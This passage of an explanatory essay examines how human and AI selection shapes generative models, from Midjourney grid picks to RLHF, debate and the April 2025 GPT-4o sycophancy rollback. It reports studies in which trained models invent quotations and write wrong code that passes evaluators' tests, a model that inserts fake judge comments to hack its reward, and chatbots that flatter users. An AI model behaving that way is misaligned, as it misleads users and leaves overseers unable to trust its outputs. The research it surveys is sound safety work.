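Falahati and colleagues conclude that if the owner and the public have no favorites in common, only the owner's favorites survive. The public can still decide which of these it dislikes least. A user who wants plain lighthouses would be choosing the plainest of the pictures the owner rates highest.

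They attribute this to the owner moving first, but the addition of exponents suggests a different explanation. With very large pools, a round multiplies each output's probability by exp(owner's reward) and by exp(public's reward), and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. The outputs with the highest total reward win. This matches Falahati and colleagues' theorems when favorites coincide or overlap, but not when they are disjoint.

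Suppose that there are now three styles of lighthouse.

| | Owner's reward | Public's reward | Total, equal turns | Total, owner selects 10 times per public pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glossy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Muted | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| Plain | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The muted style, which is nobody's favorite, wins when the two sides select equally hard, but the glossy style wins when the owner selects more than four times for each public pick. Training at β = 0.1 amounts to ten selections, so a real company may well have the power that Falahati and colleagues describe. But that power would come from the strength of training, so the public could gain influence if the company trained less aggressively. An owner that keeps only its favorites would also have this power.

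The paper's idealized equations don't settle how much influence the public has. Taken literally, they mean that each model depends only on the previous model and the owner's picks, which would leave the public with no influence.

The experiments are small and simulated. In one, the outputs were points on a plane, and the owner and the public each preferred points inside their own circle. When the circles were separate, the points ended up in the owner's circle. But the owner was also more selective, keeping 100 points from a pool of at least 1,000, while the public kept 50 out of 200.

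In another experiment, the small language model GPT-2 wrote short texts, and the owner and the public each preferred a certain length. When their preferences didn't overlap, the average length settled at around four words, while the public wanted five or six. The paper gives the owner's preferred length as one to three words in one place and three to four in another, so the outcome was either a compromise or what the owner wanted, depending on which range is correct.

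Falahati and colleagues also prove that three desirable properties can't all hold when the two sides have different favorites:

- Outputs that only one side likes best survive, for both sides.
- Swapping the owner's and the public's preferences leaves the result unchanged.
- The result doesn't depend on what the first model produced.

This theorem assumes that the original data shrinks to a negligible part of the training set. If a developer instead adds a fixed share of varied outside data in every round, simple versions of the loop can have all three properties: every style in the outside data keeps a minimum share, the two sides can select equally hard, and the starting point no longer matters. The result then depends on who chooses the outside data, in practice the company.

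According to another theorem in the paper, neither side can gain by misreporting its preferences. This is doubtful wherever exponents add. For example, with equal turns, a public that exaggerated its reward for plain lighthouses from 1 to 3 would get plain ones instead of muted ones.

A loop with several companies is harder to predict. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe the main finding of *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026): well-meant picks can have the opposite of their intended effect when models also train on one another's outputs.

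### Tastes that follow the pictures

All these models assume that people's tastes stay fixed. Wei and colleagues let them change. They describe each image by a list of features and a user's taste by a list of weights on those features, and the reward is higher when the two match. After each round of retraining, tastes move toward what the new model produces:

new taste = (1 − a) × old taste + a × average features of the model's images

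The number a sets how fast tastes change. Another setting, τ, multiplies the rewards, so a higher τ makes users choose more consistently.

Suppose 80% of the lighthouse generator's pictures are glossy, but users slightly prefer plain ones, with weights of 0.6 on plain and 0.4 on glossy. Assume very large grids, τ = 1, and retraining on picks alone. If tastes are fixed, the glossy share falls to 60% after five rounds, 35% after ten, and eventually zero. If seeing the model's output moves tastes halfway toward it in each round, users prefer glossy pictures after the first round, and the glossy share reaches 95% after five rounds and then approaches 100%.

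Wei and colleagues prove that this kind of lock-in can happen with any image or category whose features are distinct from the others', but their theorem covers only leaders that are already far ahead. For categories with no features in common, the leader must start with more than 87.5% of the output, and users' tastes must already be close to it. The lighthouse example locks in even though it starts outside these limits, so the theorem doesn't give the smallest sufficient lead.

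The team tested the loop on CIFAR-10, again with simulated users. When users started out preferring airplanes, airplanes rose from about 10% of the images to over 95% in 20 rounds. When users started out preferring cats, cats came to dominate instead. But tastes moved only 1% of the way toward the model's output each round, or at most about 18% in total. Fixed tastes would have produced much the same collapse, so these runs provide little evidence of what changing tastes add.

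Actual retraining can fall far short of the ideal. With the same settings, perfect retraining on picks from unlimited candidates would raise the share of airplanes from 10% to about 94% in one round. In the experiment, the program chose 5,000 images from 10,000 candidates, only about 1,000 of which were airplanes at first, and the network then trained on the chosen images for a limited time. The theorems may therefore be right about the direction of change but badly wrong about its speed.

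Wei and colleagues prove that, with enough reference data, the loop has a single equilibrium and reaches it from any starting point. In the experiments, training on 90% real photographs kept the ten classes close to equal, whether users initially preferred airplanes or cats.

The theorem requires much more real data than that. Even if users choose almost at random, picks must make up less than a sixth of the training set. At τ = 5, the value used in the experiments, they can make up only about one ten-billionth of it. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their constants describe the worst case.

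A simpler case gives a more useful figure. Take two styles with no features in common, reference data split evenly between them, very large grids, and tastes that have caught up with the model's output. If one style is slightly above 50%, picking multiplies its excess by 1 + τ/2. The 1 is the excess that was already there, and τ/2 comes from tastes having shifted in its favor. Mixing in reference data then multiplies the excess by the share of picks, η. An early lead therefore shrinks if

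η × (1 + τ/2) < 1

At τ = 5, a small lead starts to grow once picks make up more than about 29% of the training data. With three times as many picks, the early leader stays ahead even though some real data remains.

The choice of reference data matters as well as the amount. Wei and colleagues tried to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks each at 8% or more of the output, and assumed that real pictures of these were expensive. Evenly mixed reference data met this target when it made up 80% of the training set, but not when it made up 50%. A mixture designed for the target met it with 33% reference data and cost about a third less than the 80% even mixture. These results are from one run of 20 rounds, outside the range that the theorem covers.

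It is unclear how much the pictures real users see shape their tastes. Wei and colleagues cite experiments in which biased writing assistants changed people's opinions, but opinions are quite different from taste in images. The Discord data is more relevant, but it mostly concerns the language of prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at 645 cases in which a user tried at least ten prompts for the same picture. The prompts grew longer and used more stock phrases such as "8K" and "highly detailed". This was partly because users added details they had left out, and partly, it seems, because they learned what Midjourney responds to. The team warns that training on upscaled images and their prompts could therefore make a model respond even better to this kind of language, and less well to ordinary descriptions.

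### What Midjourney does with people's choices

It is not publicly known whether Midjourney trains on grid picks. In April 2023 the AI researcher Jim Fan guessed that it did, because an upscale is a free record of what a user preferred and would be wasted otherwise. Midjourney's *AB2013 Documentation* (2026), a disclosure required by California law, lists images from the public web, data from users, synthetic data, and human "ratings, and preferences" among its training materials. It gives no proportions and doesn't mention upscales, so nobody outside the company can tell whether Midjourney's training falls above or below the 29% line, or any other threshold.

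Midjourney openly collects ratings outside the grid. It has offered a free hour of computing time to each of the day's 2,000 most active raters, and said their ratings help improve its algorithms. In *V8 Rating Party!*, an undated call for help before the release of version 8, users saw two images at a time and chose the more beautiful one. The company warned that the images were deliberately plain and sometimes bad, so that its system could learn what people want. The final round instead showed pairs in strongly different styles.

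This differs from the loop in the theorems, where people choose only among what the current model tends to produce. A user can't pick a plain lighthouse that never appears in the grid, but can vote for one if Midjourney puts it in a rating pair. The ratings could bring back styles that picks alone would have eliminated.

Ratings also feed personalization. The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images* explains that Midjourney used to fill in whatever a prompt left open according to the combined preferences of its community. With the new feature, users who have rated or liked at least 200 images can have the model fill these gaps according to their own taste. In the exponents, this brings the training reward r closer to the user's reward s. The user who prefers plain lighthouses now gets some to choose from, but their pick adds less new information because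 the generator has already taken that preference into account.

Personalization can't correct an error that comes from comparing images. The essay *Epistemic calibration* observes that people without a trained eye tend to pick the brightest of several images because it makes the others look dull, and that shops set their display televisions to vivid colors for the same reason. Midjourney shows images side by side both in its rating pairs and in its grid of four. If the ratings have made the model's pictures too bright, a user comparing four of them is likely to pick the brightest, and may notice the problem only when the picture is on a page by itself.

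## Judging answers from a model trained to convince the judge

Reading-comprehension questions and programming problems have right answers, so researchers can check whether a person chose correctly, which is hard to do with pictures. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used both kinds of task in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* to measure how well people judge a model's answers before and after it is trained for approval.

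### Two tasks with known answers

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Wen and colleagues kept two options for each question, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. Three to five people working without a time limit had already established which option was right. A small Llama 2 model then chose an option and wrote an argument for it.

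For programming, a small Deepseek-Coder model wrote Python solutions to problems from the APPS benchmark. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

Thirty-five people hired through the freelancing site Upwork judged the reading answers. All were native English speakers, and most were teachers, writers, editors or college students. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage, although most people would need about 15 minutes to read all of it. They earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for any other. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own inputs. They earned between $1 and $9 depending on their verdict and stated confidence. The team had dropped applicants who did badly in a practice round, and evaluators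 didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

The reading model trained against two reward models. The task-specific one learned from about 8,500 human judgments of argued answers to QuALITY questions. The general one learned from about 38,700 votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two chatbots' answers.

The team had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so it designed a reward to imitate the evaluators. In a pilot study, evaluators had typically tried two or three simple inputs per program, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. Actual correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the verdicts.

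### Which answers gained approval

RLHF made people approve more answers in all three cases, while the share of right answers barely changed.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

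The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss.

The first two rows also reveal which answers gained the approval. Approving a wrong answer raises both the approval rate and the error rate, whereas approving a right answer raises approval and lowers error. If the share of right answers stays the same, then

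change in approved right answers = (change in approval − change in error) / 2

With the general reward, this comes to (9.4 − 7.4)/2 = 1, so as a share of all answers, approved right answers rose by 1 point and approved wrong answers by 8.4. In programming, almost all of the 14.3 points came from wrong programs. With the task-specific reward, approved wrong answers rose by 10.8 points while approved right answers fell by 4.8.

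Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the case, made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain the increase. The evaluators didn't try less hard either. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after the training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540).

Evaluators also became more confident in some of their mistakes, approving more wrong reading answers with 100% confidence and more wrong programs with 75% confidence. But the pay for judging programs makes those confidence figures hard to interpret. A student who thought a verdict had an even chance of being right could expect to earn $5 by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% confidence and $2 by saying they were unsure. Wen and colleagues warn against reading the figures as true probabilities.

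### What the evaluators missed

The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but the evidence it invented after training was more convincing. When asked about the funding of open-access journals, the trained model supported its answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The model's arguments also became more consistent. Before training, it spent the first half of one argument for a wrong option defending the right one, which revealed that its answer was wrong.

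Wrong programs from the original model usually failed the first test an evaluator tried, while those from the trained model could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. For one problem, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, yet the evaluator easily found the error because the code was neatly divided into parts. The trained model wrote fewer functions and more tangled loops, so evaluators who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests.

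The training reward had imitated those tests, so they were not a fully independent check. In the worked model's terms, the evaluators' error was largely the same as the training error, even though they ran the code instead of judging it by its appearance.

### Rewarding correctness instead

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models on actual correctness and had people judge the answers to 160 of the 250 questions in each task. This time more answers were right. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and approval of wrong answers rose much less than in the main experiment.

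The control also used reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain why people approved so many more wrong answers. The likely cause is that the training reward didn't match correctness, so wrong answers could earn the reward. The control also shows that the training procedure could improve correctness when it rewarded correct answers.

A correct answer can be hard to judge. The reading model in the control was rewarded only for the option it chose, so its arguments were often unconvincing and left evaluators unsure. Evaluators of the programs, by contrast, became more confident, and their confidence became more accurate.

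OpenAI found a stronger version of the reading problem in school math. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024) trained a model only to reach the right final answer and gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. The model got more problems right, but people judged its solutions more slowly and less accurately than before. The solutions had become long and solved the same problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible.

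Their remedy trains the generator against a much smaller model, the verifier, over several rounds. In each round, the verifier first learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The generator then practices two roles, both rewarded for convincing the verifier, but its solutions must be right in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role. The next round's verifier also learns from the sneaky solutions. By the end, people could judge the helpful solutions as accurately as they had judged the starting model's, and many more of the solutions were right. However, training on correctness alone produced even more right answers, and the method needs problems with known answers.

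### Whether ordinary training has this effect

Wen and colleagues presented their setup as standard RLHF. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll in the ICLR Blogposts series, disputes this based on the code. The reward models for the reading task scored arguments without access to the passage. The generator was given only a fragment of it, and for 86% to 88% of questions the fragment didn't contain enough information to determine the answer, so on those questions the generator could learn to sound right but not to be right.

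Chandna and colleagues reran the training with a general reward model and a newer version of Llama, and gave both the generator and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer Llama but again hid the passage from the reward model and gave the generator only a fragment, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

The critics did not repeat the human evaluations, the programming experiment or the training with the task-specific reward. But they found that the study's code truncated about 35% of the programming prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. According to the critique, Wen's team replied that the limits were part of the design, since real evaluators also work with limited information.

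The critique doesn't affect the finding that people who had the passage in front of them approved many more wrong answers after the model was trained. But it seriously weakens the claim that RLHF causes this by default, and the effect could be much smaller in a well-built system. The flawed setup may be closer to some everyday uses than to good practice in reading comprehension, since someone who rates a stranger's letter to a landlord, for example, hasn't seen the lease or the apartment either.

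A Google DeepMind experiment shows that a model can learn to fool a judge that has the whole problem. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on hard math problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked at about 73% and then declined, and the judge became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. One of the model's tricks was to insert fake comments from the judge, which appeared in almost every solution by 60% of the way through training. A person would probably notice them, so this result shows how an AI judge fails and doesn't replicate what Wen and colleagues found with people.

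Wen's generators had only 7 billion parameters and are now old. Newer models make fewer errors, but those that remain may be harder to find. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticize but were also better critics.

### From judging one answer to choosing among several

Wen's evaluators saw one answer at a time, whereas a user with an option set compares several. Suppose a set contains one right and one wrong program. A programmer judges each separately, approving a right program with probability h and a wrong one with probability f. If exactly one gets approval, the programmer takes it, and otherwise picks at random. The chance of ending up with the right program is

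1/2 + (h − f)/2

In Wen's programming task, f rose from 0.296 to 0.479, while h seems to have stayed about the same. The chance of picking the right program therefore falls by 9 percentage points, for example from 73% to 64% if h is 0.75. If training had raised h and f equally, people would have approved more wrong programs without becoming worse at choosing between a right program and a wrong one.

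This calculation assumes that people judge an answer the same way whether they see it alone or beside another. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that ratings of answers seen separately were inconsistent with ratings of the same answers seen in pairs for 58% of 500 comparisons. People seem to pay attention to different qualities in the two situations. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that comparison magnifies small differences in tone and style, though its judges were AI models.

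Kenton and colleagues tried training in which the judge saw two solutions and picked the better one. They hoped that a correct solution might expose the fault in a wrong one beside it, but the generator learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time. The experiment was preliminary and again used an AI judge, but it gives some reason to doubt that having more options protects the person choosing.

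The calculation also assumes that the set contains both a right and a wrong answer. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original reading setup, the trained generator chose the same letter (A or B) about 98% of the time. At that rate, four answers to one question would all argue for the same option in 92% of cases, and the user could only choose the best-written argument for it.

If the answers do disagree, the user reads a case for each option, which Wen's evaluators never had.

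### Opposing arguments

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this on QuALITY questions with judges who could not see the passage. Two copies of an AI model that had read the passage argued for opposite options, and a program marked which of their quotations appeared in the text. Human judges chose the right option 88% of the time. Accuracy was 78% when judges could question a single adviser, who argued for the right option in half the cases and the wrong one in the rest, and 60% when they had no adviser.

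The team also had a scoring model pick the most persuasive of several drafts of each argument, which is best-of-n selection directly for approval. Picking from more drafts made an AI judge less accurate when there was a single adviser. With two opposing advisers, more persuasive arguments made the judge more accurate, because this selection helped advisers more when they were defending the right option.

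Those advisers had a text that the judge lacked, which may account for much of the benefit. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave the debaters no such advantage and used a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. People judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology, and about half began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Debate can correct some of people's existing errors, but 57.6% is still not much better than guessing between two options.

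Style can still sway people who read debates. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, added devices such as jargon, extra length or fallacies to one side of debates about detective stories. This moved verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it accused the real culprit.

A critic can also take part in training. Kenton and colleagues trained their model to criticize its own solutions for the judge, which kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy by about 2 points. They had to limit the length of the criticisms because the critic otherwise won almost every time by writing more.

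### More time, practice and evidence

Time probably matters a lot in the reading task. Khan and colleagues cite 89% accuracy for people with access to the text on QuALITY's harder questions, but those people answered the questions themselves, without first reading a persuasive argument for the wrong option. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or compare evaluators of different skill, so their experiment can't show how far extra time or greater skill would have reduced the errors.

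Evidence can help when time is short, depending on what accompanies it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check facts in sentences written by Gemini, some with help from an AI fact-checker. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was unsure and right only about 60% of the time.

People working alone were right 69.3% of the time. Accuracy rose to 73.3% when they saw the fact-checker's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict. This evidence helped when the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped even more when the verdict was right, but made people less accurate than working alone when it was wrong, so there was no significant gain overall. Showing two opposing cases didn't help either. These raters could search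 the web themselves, unlike Khan's judges, who knew only what the debaters told them about the passage.

As the raters gained experience, the accuracy of people working alone rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last across the full set of sentences. By then, the search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and seeing the fact-checker's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate.

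An automatic warning would be simpler than any of these aids. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that monitors a model's internal activity. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model.

Evidence is also no more independent than the process that selects it. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), explanations built around extracts from the evidence did not make people rely more on wrong AI advice than no explanation did. But the paper warns that cherry-picked extracts could be highly persuasive, and Wen's trained model did pick misleading passages from the text to support wrong answers. A tenant who checks that a draft quotes the statute accurately could still miss an omitted exception in the statute's next paragraph.

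## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: user tests approve what user feedback trained

Companies also let people choose between whole models, instead of between drafts, through *A/B tests*. In an A/B test, a company gives a new version of its product to a random group of users, keeps everyone else on the old one, and compares how the two groups react. In April 2025, OpenAI ran such tests on an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The test users liked the update, so OpenAI released it. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them when it shouldn't have.

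### From training to rollback

The main account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2. OpenAI's reinforcement learning combined several reward signals, which scored answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked them. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Willison (2025), in a blog commentary of the same title, was surprised that this seemed to be the first time OpenAI had used the clicks this way, since it had collected them for years. But OpenAI's earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs feedback as a normal part of how the company teaches its models, so the clicks may have influenced previous versions in some other way.

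*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers next built many candidate versions with slightly different recipes. OpenAI then ran A/B tests on the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. Employees called the winning version HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

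OpenAI scores A/B tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and usage patterns. HH also did well in offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared prompts, but none of the evaluations used for release decisions tracked sycophancy. Some of the experts who test each new model by hand, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed this against the good test results and decided to launch.

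The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. Users soon complained about absurd praise. When one asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model's behavior was unacceptable. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

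The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

The cause is also uncertain. In what OpenAI calls an early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs signal probably made this worse, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. The update also changed ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, which increased sycophancy in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler explanation from inside the company, that training had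 given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Neither account describes a test of the update without the thumbs signal, which would show how much the signal contributed.

### One measure used twice

Training made answers that earn a thumbs-up more common, and the A/B test then counted thumbs-ups. Any mismatch between users' ratings and the quality of the answers therefore affected both the training and the test. Someone who describes a business plan and is told it is brilliant may not be able to tell whether the praise is deserved. They also rate the answer before acting on it and seeing what happens.

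The A/B test's other measures were not much more independent. Side-by-side preferences come from the same kind of people at the same moment. Daily visits cover a longer period, but people who enjoy flattery may come back for more of it. All these measures are also averages, which barely change when a few people are seriously harmed. After releasing a later model, GPT-5, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, which is equivalent to 560,000 people overall but only seven in a test group of 10,000.

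Testing on more users doesn't help with this, because averaging many clicks removes the noise but leaves any error that most users share.

Suppose that five candidate models reach the A/B test. Because they have all passed the same evaluations, their quality varies little, with a standard deviation of 0.5, while their flattery has a standard deviation of 1. Users' approval is the sum of the two, and the test measures it perfectly. Choosing the model with the highest approval raises quality by 0.26 on average and flattery by 1.04. An expert whose judgments of quality have an error with a standard deviation of 1, unrelated to flattery, would choose a model with the same average gain in quality and no average increase in flattery.

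OpenAI published no figures from its A/B tests, but Meta did for a similar experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would react to an answer with a heart emoji. Only about 0.1% of answers get one. They then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how much weight this reward had alongside helpfulness and safety. In an A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

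| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts received | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A company that looked only at hearts would release the third version. But that version was the least helpful, according to a reward model trained on expert annotators' comparisons, and in some conversations it said goodbye in every reply. Users often leave a heart when a conversation ends, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. At that rate, the extra goodbyes account for only about 2 of the 28 percentage points. Most of the rest probably comes from the more cheerful tone the team noticed in the chatbot's answers. The number of hearts doesn't measure whether users were better off with a more cheerful one.

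The team also checked the reward model against A/B tests of ten earlier versions that had not been trained on hearts. Its average score for each version correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. Han and colleagues see this as a strength, because a developer can predict users' reactions before a release. It also means that a developer learns little from an A/B test scored by hearts beyond what the reward model already predicted. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and the hearts were unlikely to reveal that.

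Measuring whether users stay might not have changed the choice either. When the share of answers a user gave hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of that user being active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-ups, the odds were 5% higher. These are correlations, and people who already like a chatbot are probably more likely both to react positively and to keep using it.

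### The testers as a separate check

OpenAI's expert testers used a different standard from the users. OpenAI describes them as experienced model designers who know its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave and explicitly discourages sycophancy. They also spend a lot of time with each model, and a habit of flattery is easier to notice over many conversations than in one. Someone who asks a question only to see how the model responds also has less reason to be pleased by praise.

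Some ordinary users had the same advantage that weekend. The person who asked about the soggy cereal cafe already knew it was a bad idea, so they could see at once that the encouraging reply was wrong. OpenAI lists user feedback among the signals that led to its decision on Sunday. So users could recognize the problem when they went looking for it and could say what was wrong. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer about their own plans gives much less information.

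Testers can be independent of user feedback and still judge updates poorly. "Slightly off" is vague, and neither account includes how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out fine. If they object to half of all updates, a company can't hold back every update they object to. The team that objected had also spent years making ChatGPT warmer, so its taste was not entirely independent of what users liked.

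Willison considers overruling the vibe checks the biggest mistake of the episode, and OpenAI calls the launch "the wrong call". Both judgments were made in hindsight, but the testers' doubts justified at least a specific test for sycophancy, even if they didn't justify canceling the release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, so it was feasible. It would have added much more than another A/B test with the same measures.

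### When training on approval increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the conditions under which RLHF has this effect. They look at prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, and they count an answer as sycophantic if it agrees. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over these answers and m₀ the average over answers that correct the user. For the ideal trained generator,

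new odds of agreeing = p/(1 − p) × m₁/m₀

Training increases sycophancy whenever m₁ is larger than m₀. Suppose the starting model agrees 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 more than every correcting one. After training, the model agrees 29% of the time at β = 1 and 97% of the time at β = 0.1. If the starting model always corrects the user, its agreement rate stays at zero after training.

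When training is weak, only the average rewards of correcting and agreeing answers matter, but when it is strong, a few very high scores can reverse the result. Suppose that correcting answers all score 1, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and the most charming 10% score 3. Correcting answers have the higher average, and weak training (β = 2) lowers the rate of agreement from 20% to 17%, but stronger training (β = 0.5) raises it to 58%. A developer who tests a mild version of the training could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about a stronger one.

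Best-of-n selection also makes agreement more frequent if agreeing answers are more common near the top of the ranking.

Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in reward to the raters who compare answers. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, agreeing answers have the higher average reward if the average log odds of a rater preferring them to correcting answers are positive. This average can be negative even if most raters prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs. For example, if raters prefer the agreeing answer by 55% to 45% in nine pairs out of ten, but reject it by 95% to 5% in the tenth, the average log odds are −0.11 and correcting answers have the higher average reward.

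The team then measured how often real reward models favor agreement. Each prompt asked a factual question and included a mistaken suggestion from the user. For each one, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the suggestion and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. On those prompts, choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made sycophancy more common, while on the others it made sycophancy less common. The shared error therefore affects a minority of these prompts, and on the rest, a second round of selection would favor the correct answer again.

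Earlier results are mixed in the same way. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analyzed comparisons that Anthropic collected to train helpful models. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, but any single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by at most about 6%. A reward model trained on human preferences also rewarded truthfulness. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) found that one openly available reward model did not encourage flattering feedback on users' poems.

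Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users may be riskier to train on than comparisons by hired raters. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training becomes more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own prompts, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it. They have not tested this, but if it is true, it applies to both OpenAI's training on user feedback and its user tests, since the person who clicks has normally also written the prompt. Only that person knows what they wanted, so their click can be the most informative as well as the most biased.

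Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing agreement is β × log(m₁/m₀), or zero if correcting answers already have the advantage. In the first example above, it is 0.5, the same as the advantage that agreeing answers had. To apply the penalty, the developer needs a program that can detect agreement, including implicit agreement, and a model trained against such a program may learn to exploit the program's mistakes. The team proves that this penalty changes the trained model as little as possible, but has not tried it in training.

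### Whether people prefer flattering answers

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on advice about personal conflicts, with 2,405 people in total. In one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their past with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

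People who talked to the sycophantic version rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They were also 25% more convinced they had been in the right, and 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. An A/B test would have measured the first two effects but not the others. The comparison version condemned what people had done, and the experiments had no neutral version, so part of the difference may be dislike of being condemned.

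GPT-4o was sycophantic before the April update. In the preprint of the same work, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested a November 2024 version and ten other models on Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to have behaved badly. On average, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people briefly discuss a personal problem with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, all unlabeled, and choose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

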